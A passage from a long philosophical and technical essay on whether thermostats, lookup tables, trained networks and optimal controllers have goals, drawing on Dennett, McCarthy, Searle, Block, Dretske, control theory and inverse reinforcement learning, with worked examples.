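- If the balance between disturbance and correction must come from the way the system is built, a steam engine with a governor passes. The governor regulates the engine's speed, and the balance disappears when someone disconnects it. But the marble passes too, since it stops returning to the bottom when someone smashes the bowl.

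Requiring a complex chain of causes doesn't help either. Bedau imagines a pendulum on a rubber band whose temperature depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. The causes are very indirect, but the pendulum still has no goal.

The cyberneticists Francis Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn propose a different condition in Principia Cybernetica's *Goal-directedness*. A goal-directed system has to intervene to maintain a state that would not otherwise be an equilibrium, whereas a stable system returns to equilibrium without effort. This condition also separates the first two heaters. If someone cools the house to 15 °C on a 5 °C day, the timer's house eventually returns to its usual temperatures, so it too is persistent and plastic. But the timer runs as before, and the house recovers only because a cooler house loses less heat. After three steps, it is still about 3.6 °C colder than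 it would have been without the cooling. The thermostat keeps the heating on and brings the house above 20 °C in the same three steps.

Using power isn't enough to make a system goal-directed, because an electromagnet can hold a pendulum off-centre while drawing the same current wherever the pendulum is. But the thermostat changes how much energy the heating supplies as the error changes. The 1943 classification came close to combining energy use with this adjustment, since it required purposeful behaviour to be active and feedback to depend on error. The marble is passive, because its energy comes from whatever pushed it. When Rosenblueth and Wiener later counted the compass needle as purposeful, they gave up the requirement of activity, which would have excluded the marble.

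Bedau himself thinks that goal-directedness requires value, which the marble lacks because its return to the bottom of the bowl need not benefit anything. If an animal used a marble in a bowl as its organ of balance, the marble would move exactly as before but would be part of a goal-directed system. A steam engine's governor qualifies because it benefits the people who use the engine, and the same reasoning covers the thermostat in an occupied house. The reasoning fits less well if the occupants leave for good and the thermostat keeps heating the empty rooms. The heating then benefits nobody, but it would be odd to say that the thermostat has stopped being goal-directed.

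Other writers accept that very simple systems have goals of a sort. *Mind Everywhere* treats persistence and plasticity as enough for the lowest forms of goal-seeking and reserves consciousness and problem-solving for higher ones. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* considers the objection that thermostats can't have goals, and replies that full-blown goals must have evolved from minimal versions. It calls simple self-regulating circuits a good candidate for the "hydrogen atom" of goal-directed activity.

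Babcock and McShea, in *Agency as Internal Control*, go further and call a rock falling down a well minimally goal-directed. In their view, a goal-directed object gets its direction from a larger structure around it, which they call a field. A dung beetle, for instance, walks away from a dung pile by following polarised light in the sky, and loses its way if experimenters fit it with a shield that hides the sky. The beetle needs its brain and legs to walk, but they contain no information about which way leads away from the pile. Gravity directs the rock in the same sense. By this reasoning, the surrounding air directs the thermostat.

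Babcock and McShea separate having a goal from having agency. An object has agency to the extent that the structures directing it lie inside it, so a bacterium has some and a rock has almost none. Like Steward, they take agency to involve an agent's power over its own movements, but they think this power is compatible with determinism. They say one thing controls another if changes in the first reliably produce changes in the second. By this definition, someone who throws dice in a deterministic world determines how they land but doesn't control it. Babcock and McShea accept the surprising consequences that a hurricane has a little agency and that a bacterium wandering aimlessly has more than one following a trail of food. Their measure therefore ranks systems by how many levels of control they contain, regardless of who or what put those levels there, and is a poor guide to how well the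 systems pursue goals.

### Who sets the set-point?

A thermostat responds to the gap between the room's temperature and its set-point, but it does not determine the set-point. William Powers, who developed perceptual control theory, used this to distinguish the machines of cybernetics from living things. A diagram printed in Powers (1989), *Living Control Systems*, shows a comparator calculating the difference between a sensed signal and a reference signal that arrives from above. According to *To Mix or Not To Mix?*, Powers held that processes inside an organism set its reference values, whereas a human sets them for an engineered controller. He applied the same idea to body temperature, relationships and careers.

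The reference signal can come from another control system. When a person who feels cold turns a thermostat's dial up to 23 °C, the person's temperature regulation sets the goal for the heating. Whether a set-point comes from inside or outside a system therefore depends on where one draws the system's boundary. An and colleagues' learned controller, which chose the set-points, was outside the heating but inside the hybrid system as a whole. The same question then applies to the comfort range that the engineers wrote into the reward.

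*Agency* (2024) describes human action as nested control systems of this kind. The lowest are muscle spindles, which sense how far a muscle has stretched. Reflexes are above them, followed by actions learned from their consequences. Each level uses negative feedback to reduce deviations from its set-point, and a higher level sets the goal. The Self, the brain's model of the agent, is at the top and compares possible plans by simulating them. When an action becomes a habit, control passes to a more automatic level, and an unexpected change can return it to a higher one.

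*Agency* places these systems on a scale from clearly deterministic to clearly volitional. But being higher in the hierarchy doesn't make a system less deterministic. A programmer could write two nested controllers, one choosing set-points for the other by fixed rules, and the pair would be as deterministic as a single thermostat. The scale is easier to defend as a measure of how many ways a system can change its behavior when circumstances change.

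In *Agency and Intentionality*, the psychologist Michael Tomasello (2025) argues that because evolution cannot prepare an organism for every situation, some organisms work as feedback control systems that pursue goals, choose how to pursue them in the current situation and monitor what happens. Spinuzzi (2023) quotes the parts of the model from Tomasello's earlier book: a goal or reference value, a sensing device, and a device that compares the two and makes a decision. *Free Will Agency and Evolution* (emptywheel, 2023), a reader's account of the same book, compares the model to a thermostat.

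A thermostat has simple versions of all three parts, but it lacks the flexibility in new situations that Tomasello finds even in ancient vertebrates. If the boiler fails, the thermostat keeps signalling for heat, while a cold person can put on a coat or light a fire. A controller with more options could do better, whether engineers wrote its rules or trained it.

### Does the goal belong to the designer?

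Someone could accept this account of how a thermostat works and still say that the goal belongs to its maker. Principia Cybernetica similarly distinguishes the primary goals of thermostats and automatic pilots, which designers build in, from the goal of survival, which natural selection built into living things.

Nahas defends a stronger version. A knife has an extrinsic purpose, which it gets from the person who makes or uses it. Organisms have intrinsic purposes, because their own activity is directed towards growth, survival and reproduction. Extrinsic purposes depend on intrinsic ones, so in Nahas's view comparing animals to machines cannot explain animals' purposes. He draws on Jonas's example of a machine that replaces a ship's pilot. The machine can steer the same course, but to explain why the ship follows that course, one still has to mention what somebody wants. Jonas thought such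 explanations end only with living things, which have to keep acting to go on existing.

A critic might reply that animals got their goals from natural selection, just as thermostats got theirs from engineers. Nahas can answer that natural selection does not want anything, so an animal's goals have no earlier owner. This distinguishes thermostats from animals but not from trained networks, because engineers choose the rewards and data that shape a network, and a network that controls a boiler does not have to keep itself alive.

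The argument also conflates what the designer wanted with what the device brings about, and these can differ. Suppose an installer mounts the thermostat above a radiator, where the air is 5 °C warmer than in the rest of the room. The thermostat will keep its sensor near 20 °C and the room near 15 °C, although the designer, owner and installer all wanted a warm room. To predict what the heating will do, an engineer has to know that the device holds its sensor reading steady. The designer's purpose explains why the thermostat exists, but an engineer who relied on it here would make the wrong prediction. One causal definition of agency instead counts the designer as part of the system.

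The philosopher Fred Dretske gave a reason to think learning does matter. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he discussed a thermostat with a metal strip that bends as the room cools and closes a switch. The strip operates the switch because its bending indicates the temperature, but only because a designer who knew this connected the two. In an animal that learns, success strengthens the link between an internal state and a movement, so the state can come to control the movement because of what it indicates, without anyone arranging the connection. Dretske thought that what the state means then helps to explain the animal's behaviour, whereas the designer's reasons explain the thermostat's.

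Like Dretske's animal, the network that engineers trained to control a boiler learned from the results of its behavior. Training strengthened the connection between low readings and switching the boiler on, because switching it on at low readings led to higher rewards. The engineers chose the reward but didn't have to make that connection by hand. On Dretske's view, the trained network might therefore have its own reason for switching the boiler on, while the thermostat does not.

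But the difference lies entirely in the network's history. If a programmer happened to write down the same weights without training, the two networks would be physically alike and would respond identically to every input. Dretske would still have grounds for treating them differently, but Covrigaru and Lindsay would not, because they think a built-in goal is still the system's own.

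## Dennett's intentional stance and the lookup-table objection

Like Covrigaru and Lindsay, Daniel Dennett would treat a trained network and a hand-written copy of it alike. In his view, a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict its behavior by assuming that it has them, and this method works equally well for both networks.

### Three ways to predict a system

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, described three strategies for predicting what a system will do. Someone who takes the physical stance predicts from the system's materials and the laws of nature. A cook does this when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner too long. Someone who takes the design stance ignores the physics and assumes that the system will do what its designer intended. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery, although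 the prediction may fail if someone fills the clock with liquid helium. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predicts that it will act to get what it wants.

These predictions are often loose but still useful. A chess player usually has many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen have any merit. An opponent who assumes that the player wants to win can ignore the rest.

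Dennett calls something an intentional system if the intentional stance, which treats it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, makes its behaviour "reliably and voluminously predictable". He holds that having beliefs is nothing more than being predictable in this way. The stance works on people, most other mammals and chess computers, and to a small extent on clams and thermostats. In *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), he wrote that such a system qualifies "whatever its innards", so on his view it doesn't matter whether the system runs on written rules or trained weights.

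A system meets this definition only if the intentional stance adds some predictive power. Later mathematical versions of the stance make this requirement precise. Dennett illustrates it with the lectern in his lecture room, which one could describe as believing that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wanting above all to stay there. The lectern does stay put, but Dennett excludes it because anyone describing it this way already knew that it would do nothing and chose the beliefs and desires to fit.

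The thermostat is a doubtful case by this standard, since anyone with the list of its 802 responses can predict every switch without mentioning a desire. But a clever enough observer could also predict what people do without mentioning their desires. The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested imagining Martians who are such good physicists that they can predict the stock market days ahead by tracking particles. To them, people would be as simple as thermostats are to engineers. People might then seem to have beliefs only from the point of view of less clever observers.

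Dennett replied that the Martians would miss something real. When a stockbroker phones in an order for 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians can predict the exact movements of the broker's fingers, but they do not see that countless other movements, or a different broker, would have had the same effect on the market. Dennett also imagined a human and a Martian competing to predict what happens after a woman says on the phone that someone is coming home within the hour, is bringing the boss to dinner and should pick up some wine. The human overhears her and predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian reaches the same prediction only by calculating everything that happens on the way, including a narrowly avoided collision. Dennett says that anyone is free to take the intentional stance or not, but that whether it works is an objective fact.

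Dennett's Martians have, in effect, a complete list of responses for every human being. If having such a list meant that a system had no goals, the stockbroker would have no goals either.

### What a thermostat's states are about

Dennett grants a simple thermostat about half a dozen beliefs and fewer desires, but argues that they have little content. The thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. With a different sensor and output, the same mechanism could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Strictly, we can say only that it takes some quantity to be too high or too low and responds accordingly. Its states are about the temperature of this room because someone connected it to this sensor and this boiler.

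He then imagines giving the device more connections to the world. It gets an eye that can recognise shivering people and an ear so that they can tell it how cold they are. It learns enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it is in Winnipeg in December. It also chooses its fuel, buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. Each addition gives its internal states a larger role in inference, both as conclusions drawn from other states and as premises for further conclusions. It also makes the device harder to use for anything else. Nobody could simply move it to a water tank, because so little of what it does would work there. As the possible alternatives shrink, its states become more specifically about heat and about this room.

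Dennett finds "no magic moment" at which a thermostat turns into a system that really represents its surroundings. He thinks people differ from thermostats in degree, but so greatly that understanding a thermostat's insides tells us very little about a person's.

Engineers could make each of these additions with written rules, trained components or both. The small network trained to replace the 19/21 °C thermostat is connected to the world in the same way. By Dennett's reasoning, its states are no more about heat than the thermostat's, even though it learned from the results of its actions.

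### McCarthy and Searle on the beliefs of thermostats

Two years earlier, the computer scientist John McCarthy defended a similar position in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). He discussed a thermostat that switches one degree either side of its setting, like the 19/21 °C thermostat. He ascribed three possible beliefs to it, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribed no other beliefs to it, including any about whether the heating is on.

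McCarthy admitted that nobody needs to ascribe these beliefs to a thermostat to understand it, and that he was partly trying to provoke people who thought such talk was sloppy. But he held that ascribed beliefs should be reasonably consistent, change sensibly with new observations and explain the machine's behaviour as a way of achieving its goals. They should also be as few as possible, so a stone has none. A car is more complex than a thermostat, but it is hard to think of any beliefs or goals that a car has, so complexity is not the main test.

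McCarthy also considered a program whose complete listing we have, so that we could in principle work out its behaviour in any environment. We might still be unable to observe its current state, and simulating it together with its surroundings might be a billion times too slow. Some general statements we want to make about it could not be established by any finite number of simulations. Talk of beliefs can also help people find faults. When the upstairs of his house became too hot, McCarthy wondered whether the thermostat there wrongly believed that it was cold, or the furnace's thermostat wrongly believed that the water was. In fact, a controller had tried to turn off the hot water but couldn't, because a valve was stuck.

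McCarthy's most extreme example is John Conway's Game of Life, a completely deterministic world. Each cell in a grid is on or off, and a fixed rule determines its next state from its own state and those of its eight neighbours. Computers can be built out of these cells, and McCarthy imagined robots built this way that know the rule and the starting state of the whole grid. They still could not calculate the future before it happened, because a robot with a general shortcut could predict its own next action and then do something else. McCarthy claimed, without proof, that a successful robot would have to treat the other robots as having beliefs and purposes. If he is right, the intentional stance can be indispensable even to observers who know their world is deterministic.

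The philosopher John Searle rejected McCarthy's claim that a thermostat can have beliefs. He held that the study of the mind starts from such facts as people having beliefs and thermostats lacking them, and that a theory denying these facts must be false. He also argued that if a thermostat had beliefs, so would a telephone and a light switch, and nobody could say what distinguishes minds from everything else.

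McCarthy answered in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980) that telephones and light switches do not qualify as having beliefs. He argued that ascribing beliefs to a machine is useful only when it is the best way to express what someone knows about it, which is sometimes true of thermostats. For example, one can tell a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, so it will turn off the furnace. McCarthy compared thermostats to the numbers 0 and 1, which a number system should include even though nobody would need the system for those two alone.

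Searle could accept that the candle explanation is useful and still deny that the thermostat thinks anything. But he asserted his starting point without argument, and his wider position doesn't support the idea that learning makes the difference. In his best-known thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written instructions for handling the symbols. Searle concludes that a computer running the same program would understand no more Chinese than the person does. He said the same about a program that simulates every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. A person could carry out a frozen network's multiplications and additions by hand, so the argument applies to trained networks as much as to hand-written programs.

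### Block's table of conversations

Dennett's account makes a system's beliefs depend on what it does and would do. Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that no account of this kind can be right about intelligence, by which he meant the possession of thought or reason. He rejected the idea that a machine is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to whatever anyone types.

Block imagined programmers who write down every possible hour-long typed conversation in which at least one party's contributions are sensible. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types sentence A, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. If the person then types C, the machine does the same with the conversations that begin with A, B and C. In another version, the programmers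 store only one reply to each possible sequence, which makes the machine deterministic. Block did not think this made it any more or less intelligent. The machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", he wrote, and any clever remark it makes is one that a programmer thought of.

The machine is the limiting case of a rule-based system, with a separate rule for every situation. Block took an estimate that there are 10<sup>30</sup> grammatical English sentences of 20 words, and assumed that 10<sup>15</sup> of them make sense. With 100 sentences in an hour, there would be (10<sup>15</sup>)<sup>100</sup> = 10<sup>1500</sup> strings. The deterministic version is smaller, because only the person's 50 sentences can vary:

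replies to store = 10<sup>15</sup> + 10<sup>30</sup> + … + 10<sup>750</sup> ≈ 10<sup>750</sup>

The observable universe contains roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. If each atom could store one reply, the universe could hold the about 10<sup>75</sup> replies needed to cover the person's first five sentences, but not the 10<sup>90</sup> needed to cover the sixth.

Most rule-based systems do not store a separate response for every input, as a lookup table does. If the thermostat's thermometer reported thousandths of a degree instead of tenths, the complete list of its responses would grow from 802 lines to 80,002, but the thermostat would still need only two comparisons.

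Block's argument is about intelligence, but one can adapt it to goals. Suppose the programmers write the machine's replies as Aunt Bertha would give them if she wanted to find out whether her nephew has a job. If the nephew talks about the weather, the machine's next few remarks lead back to work. If he says he has been busy, it asks what he has been busy with. For the whole hour, the machine behaves exactly like someone pursuing a goal, but it does nothing except look up the next line.

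### Replies to Block

The simplest reply is that nobody could build such a table. Block answered that a definition of intelligence has to be right even about machines that are only conceivable. Dennett, who responded to an early version of Block's paper in 1978, proposed a different definition, on which intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly without an exponential explosion in the amount of search. Block pointed out that this condition is about how a machine produces its answers, so anyone who adopts it concedes that behaviour isn't enough. The condition might even exclude people, because their brains may only postpone the explosion long enough to get by.

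The table's size matters more as a point about evidence. No real machine could hold Block's table, so a machine that can talk sensibly for an hour about anything must produce its replies in some more compact way. In *True Believers*, Dennett reasons similarly that the brain must use some compact and extendable system of representation, perhaps one resembling a language, though he thinks this is far from certain. Behaviour is much weaker evidence in small worlds, where tables are practical. A drone's steering policy on a 10 × 10 grid, for instance, fits into 10,000 entries.

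Another reply is that the machine's intelligence is real but belongs to the people who filled the table. Block agrees, and compares the machine to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. But he denies that a machine's intelligence always belongs to its designers, so his argument does not support the view that a rule-based system's goals are always its designer's. If engineers built a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems, he says, its intelligence would be its own, just as people's intelligence is their own even if their parents did a great deal to produce it.

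In a footnote, he adds that the table would be just as unintelligent if it had arisen by a cosmic accident. It is unintelligent because its processing is so elementary. If so, filling the table by training would not make it intelligent either. Serbinowska and colleagues got their lists of drone moves from trained networks, but looking up a move in one of those lists is as simple as looking up one of Aunt Bertha's replies.

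Block concludes that behaviour alone is not enough for intelligence. He claims only that at least one kind of processing rules intelligence out, not that everything intelligent must work as people do. If we met Martians who behaved like us but whose minds worked differently, he writes, it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent.

### Which organisation matters?

The lookup table is a problem for people who deny that rule-based systems have goals. If behaviour determines whether a system has a goal, the table has Aunt Bertha's goal, even though it consists entirely of written rules. They could argue that internal organisation determines this instead, in which case the table may have no goal, but they would still have to say which kind of organisation it lacks.

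Block says that the lookup table lacks "richness" of processing, which may have something to do with applying general principles of learning and problem solving, though he wishes he could say more. Jonathan Bennett suggests a more definite test in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many sensory inputs, and no single chemical explanation covers exactly those cases. The explanation that the animal wants food does cover them, so it adds information that is missing from the chemistry.

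The 19/21 °C thermostat fails this test because a single mechanism explains everything it does. A trained network that has learned only two thresholds also fails. Dennett's enriched thermostat might pass, since it can keep the room warm by switching on the boiler, buying fuel or finding a draught. List's realist version of the stance makes a similar distinction.

We can't tell whether a system has the right organisation just from knowing that it was written by hand. A\*, the hand-written route finder, compares routes to a destination, whereas looking up a drone's move in a list involves no comparison. Someone could still avoid both halves of the dilemma by agreeing with Dretske that whether a system has goals depends on its history. But they would then have to accept that one of two physically identical networks could have goals while the other has none.

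### When people treat machines as having goals

Psychologists have studied when people take the intentional stance. Their experiments can help explain why people assume that rule-following machines have no goals, but they cannot test whether the assumption is true.

In 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short film of two triangles and a disc moving around a box. Almost all the students who were asked only to describe the film told a story about living beings that chased, fought and hid. Movement alone was enough to prompt talk of goals, but such talk does not always reflect what people believe. *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior* gives the example of a cartoon in which Donald Duck chases two chipmunks that want his pancakes. Viewers follow the characters' intentions without believing that the characters exist.

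People's beliefs about what controls an agent also affect how they respond to it. According to *Intentional Mindset Toward Robots*, a review of earlier research, people who believe they are playing against a machine cooperate less readily in the prisoner's dilemma. They also do not punish the other player in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split money and the other can reject the offer. *The influence of human agency beliefs on ascribing gaze-signalled communicative intent* describes similar effects with robots and on-screen characters. People may respond differently to where these agents look if they think a human rather than a computer controls them.

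Students do not always distinguish sharply between people and machines when predicting behaviour. In an experiment in *The interrelationship between concepts about agency and students' use of teachable-agent learning*, 62% of students' predictions about a person's behaviour were intentional, compared with 47% for a computer. In the control group, however, the figures were 52% and 49%, which did not differ reliably.

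Beliefs about consciousness affect whether people judge a robot to be free and responsible. Nahmias, Allen and Loveall, in *When Do Robots Have Free Will?*, describe a study by Joshua Shepherd about a humanoid robot that finds a wallet and either steals or returns it. Participants tended to consider the robot free and responsible if Shepherd had told them that such robots are conscious, but not if he had told them that such robots aren't, even though the robot behaved the same way in both cases. However, these judgments concern freedom and responsibility, and a system could lack both and still have goals.

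The experiment that comes closest to testing the effect of programming used rock, paper, scissors. Abu-Akel, Apperly and colleagues (2020), in *Re-imaging the intentional stance*, noticed that earlier brain-imaging studies had compared a human opponent who was trying to win with a computer that followed simple rules, so any difference might have come from the opponent being a computer or from its following rules. They told 24 students they would play four opponents: a professional player, a person following a fixed script, an intelligent program that could analyse their strategy, and a program following a fixed script. A computer actually chose every move at random. None of the students expressed doubt about who the opponents were, and they won about equally often against all four.

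Brain regions that people use to think about others' beliefs and desires were more active when the students thought their opponent was playing to win than when they thought it was following a script. Only two of these regions were more active when the students thought they were playing a human rather than a computer. The students' beliefs about how the opponent chose its moves therefore seem to have affected more of this network than their beliefs about whether it was human.

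This fits the common view that rule-following machines have no goals, but the scripted opponents also differed from the others because they ignored the other player's moves. In that respect they resembled the timer that runs a heater at every second step, not the thermostat. The intelligent program was supposed to respond to the students' play, but Abu-Akel and colleagues did not say whether people had written its rules or it had learned them. Their results therefore cannot show how people would react to an opponent that follows written rules and also responds to their moves.

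## Mathematical results on rules that equal optimisers

In the rock, paper, scissors study by Abu-Akel and colleagues, the students thought each opponent was either following a script or playing to win. Mathematically, a system can do both. An optimiser compares the possible actions and takes the one with the lowest expected cost or the highest expected reward. If a fixed rule picks the same action as the optimiser in every situation, the two have the same policy, and nobody can tell them apart by watching what they do.

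### Kalman's inverse problem

Engineers who design an optimal controller usually start with a cost function, which is a utility function with the sign reversed, and calculate the rule that minimises the total cost. In 1964, the control theorist Rudolf Kalman started instead with a fixed feedback rule and asked whether it is optimal for some cost function. *Continuous-Time Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control Problem* (2018) calls this the existence part of the inverse problem.

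In a simple case, x is the distance of some quantity from its target, and the controller changes it by u at each step:

next x = x + u

Each step incurs a penalty of qx² + ru², where q ≥ 0 weights the error x and r > 0 weights the effort u. The rule u = −0.5x halves the error at every step, and it is optimal when q = 0.5 and r = 1.

To see why, note that doubling x and every later u would multiply every cost by four. The lowest possible total cost from x must therefore have the form px² for some number p. The best u minimises the cost of the present step plus the lowest possible cost from the next state:

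0.5x² + u² + p(x + u)²

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives u = −px/(1 + p). With this u, the whole expression must equal px², so p = 0.5 + p/(1 + p). The only positive solution is p = 1, so the optimal rule is u = −0.5x.

The rule u = −1.5x also brings the error to zero, but it overshoots. It takes x to −0.5x, then to 0.25x, and so on. The squared errors are the same as under the halving rule, and they add up to (1 + ¼ + 1/16 + …)x² = (4/3)x². But each correction is three times as large, so the squared effort is nine times as large:

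- Total cost of u = −0.5x: (4/3)(q + 0.25r)x²
- Total cost of u = −1.5x: (4/3)(q + 2.25r)x²

The second total is higher for every permitted q and r, so the overshooting rule is never optimal. More generally, a rule u = −kx with k between 0 and 1 is optimal when q/r = k²/(1 − k). If k is between 1 and 2, the rule still stabilises the system but isn't optimal for any cost of this form.

Both rules are deterministic, and a person could write either of them in one line. Only one matches an optimiser.

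### Optimal thresholds

Threshold rules can be optimal too. Suppose a shop sells 10 units a week and pays 80 for each delivery and 1 a week to store each unit. If it orders Q units whenever the shelf is empty, it pays 800/Q a week for deliveries and Q/2 for storage. Orders of 40 cost 20 + 20 = 40 a week, while orders of 20 or 80 both cost 50. The best policy is to wait until the shelf is empty and then order 40.

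In 1960, the economist Herbert Scarf proved that a rule of the same kind remains optimal when demand is random, under standard assumptions about the costs of storage and shortages. The rule uses two numbers, s and S. When stock falls below s, the shop orders enough to bring the total up to S, and otherwise it orders nothing. S is higher than s because each delivery has a fixed fee, which makes small orders wasteful.

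The gap between 19 and 21 °C has a similar justification if switching the boiler causes wear. In the model house at 5 °C outside, the penalty can be defined as the squared distance from 20 °C plus c for every switch. The thermostat's cycle of two steps on and two off then has an average penalty of 1.24 + 0.5c per step, and alternating at every step has 0.62 + c. When c is between about 1.2 and 6, the thermostat's cycle has a lower average penalty than either alternating or a cycle of three steps on and three off. The rule is therefore at least a sensible solution to this optimisation problem, although nobody gave the device the problem. Comparing only three cycles doesn't prove that the rule is the best possible one.

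### Storing an optimiser's answers

Model predictive control is a common way to run an optimiser inside a machine. At each step, the controller uses a model of the system to find the best sequence of actions for the next few steps. It carries out the first action, measures the result and plans again. Such a controller has the parts that mechanistic accounts of goals usually require, since it searches for actions that bring about an outcome it represents. But the search takes time, which is a problem for fast machines with small processors.

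In explicit model predictive control, engineers solve the planning problem in advance for every possible state. For a linear system with quadratic costs and linear limits on its actions, the solution divides the possible states into flat-sided regions and gives a linear formula for the best action in each. The machine then only has to look up the region that contains its current state and apply that region's formula.

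The earlier example needs only three regions. Suppose that the controller can change x by at most 1 per step, looks one step ahead, and uses (x + u)² as its estimate of all later costs. It minimises 0.5x² + u² + (x + u)², as before, but now u must lie between −1 and 1. The solution is:

- if x is below −2, u = 1
- if x is between −2 and 2, u = −0.5x
- if x is above 2, u = −1

An engineer could replace the optimiser with this list of its exact answers, and the machine would behave identically. Yet on a mechanistic account that requires search, the machine would lose its goal. Someone who holds that account would have to say that the optimisation now belongs to the process that created the list.

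The stored regions are exact, unlike the decision tree that An and colleagues fitted to their heating optimiser. But the number of regions can grow very quickly as engineers add limits or look further ahead.

### From networks to rules

A neural network can also implement the three-region rule. Two ReLUs, the units that turn negative numbers into zero, are enough:

u = 1 − ½ max(0, x + 2) + ½ max(0, x − 2)

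When x is below −2, both units output zero and u is 1. Between −2 and 2, only the first unit is active, so u is −0.5x. Above 2, both are active and u is −1. Testing whether x + 2 is positive and, if so, whether x − 2 is positive turns the network back into a decision tree. The same policy can thus take the form of an optimiser, a set of rules or a network, here without any training.

*Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) explains that larger ReLU networks also apply a linear formula in each region. But the number of regions can be enormous. In *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, Lee and Jaakkola (2019) showed that M neurons are enough to represent a tree with 2<sup>M</sup> end points, so thirty neurons could represent a tree with over a billion. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* notes that finding and storing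 all the regions is difficult.

Engineers who can accept an approximation can get much smaller trees. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, which uses a trained network as a teacher. VIPER records what the network would do in many situations and fits a tree to the records, giving most weight to situations where a wrong move would do the most harm. The tree then plays. VIPER adds the network's moves for the situations the tree reached and fits a new tree to all the records. After many rounds, it keeps the best tree.

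For the video game Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes (questions and end points). The tree and the network both averaged 21.0 points over their test games, the highest possible score. The network worked from images of the screen, while the tree received numbers such as the ball's position and velocity. An older method that did not weight the situations needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. On a simpler task, keeping a pole upright on a moving cart, a tree with a single question achieved a perfect score. On the hardest task, controlling a simulated running robot, a tree with 9,757 nodes scored 4,014 and the network scored 4,189.

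A tree can get a perfect score without copying the network perfectly. In a simplified version of Pong, a 31-node tree also scored the maximum in testing, but when Bastani and colleagues used a program that checks logical formulas to look for ways the tree could lose, they found one. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The network did not have this flaw. After the researchers added one more question at the top of the tree, the program proved that the tree never loses.

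VIPER can also learn from an optimiser. Bastani and colleagues used one that plans the cart's movements from a model of the cart and pole. The resulting tree had one question and a linear formula at each of its two ends. They proved that this tree brings the pole back to upright after small disturbances. The tree copied from a network did not do this.

According to *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), people can always look up which rules led one of VIPER's trees to an action, but they cannot work through a deep tree's computations themselves. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance, so some of their complexity may be avoidable.

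### Every policy is optimal for some reward

Matching an optimiser is not enough to show that a rule has a goal. Kalman's question had an interesting answer in the scalar example only because the cost had to have the form qx² + ru². If any cost is allowed, Rohin Shah's point about utility functions applies, and even u = −1.5x is optimal, because it minimises (u + 1.5x)². One could write a similar cost for Block's table of conversations.

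Constant rewards are an even simpler example. If every outcome is worth the same, no policy does better than any other, so all of them are optimal. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell studied how to infer a reward function from observed behaviour and found that a large set of rewards usually fits. They proposed choosing a reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible. That is a reasonable way to pick one candidate, but it does not show that the system uses that reward.

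Many of the competing rewards are less trivial. Suppose a travel agent program gets a bonus for each move that brings the traveller closer to London and an equal penalty for each move away. These extra rewards add up to the same total over every complete route from the same starting point to London, so the best route stays the best. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends an earlier proof about such changes and describes every change to a reward that leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

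Observing the system in another environment can rule out some rewards. If the shop's delivery fee rises from 80 to 320, the cheapest order size rises from 40 units to 80. A program that recalculates would switch to 80, while one that stores the old rule would keep ordering 40, even though the two behaved identically before the fee rose.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses changes of this kind to narrow down the possible rewards, but no number of experiments can rule out a constant reward. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) gives a stronger result for agents whose objective also favours random choices. If such an agent has the same reward in two sufficiently different environments, an observer can recover that reward up to a constant.

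These methods assume that the system is optimising something. An observer who assumed this about the stored rule could explain the unchanged orders by supposing that storage now costs 4 a week per unit, which would make 40 the cheapest order again. This explanation would fit every order but get the shop's storage cost wrong.

### Must a good controller contain a model?

Some theorems are meant to show what a system must contain, given what it achieves. The internal model principle, which came up in the open-window example, concerns controllers that cancel disturbances completely. Suppose something pushes x up by 1 at every step, so that next x = x + u + 1. Under the rule u = −0.5x, x no longer reaches the target. It settles at 2, where the correction of −1 balances the push.

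An engineer can fix this by adding a running total z, which grows by 0.1x at each step, and using the rule u = −0.5x − z. Now x settles at 0 and z settles at 1, which equals the disturbance. Like the disturbance, z then stays constant without further input, so in this small sense the controller contains a model of the disturbance. If the disturbance rose and fell in a regular wave, the controller would need a part that could produce the same wave.

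Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, set out a general version of the principle. It assumes that the source of the disturbances runs by itself and the controller cannot affect it, that the controller can observe the whole state of the thing it controls, and that the combined system eventually reaches the target states and stays there, wherever it starts. The proof also needs an assumption that Baltieri and colleagues find difficult to motivate. The 19/21 °C thermostat never cancels a disturbance exactly, because the temperature keeps cycling, so the classical principle does not require it to contain a model.

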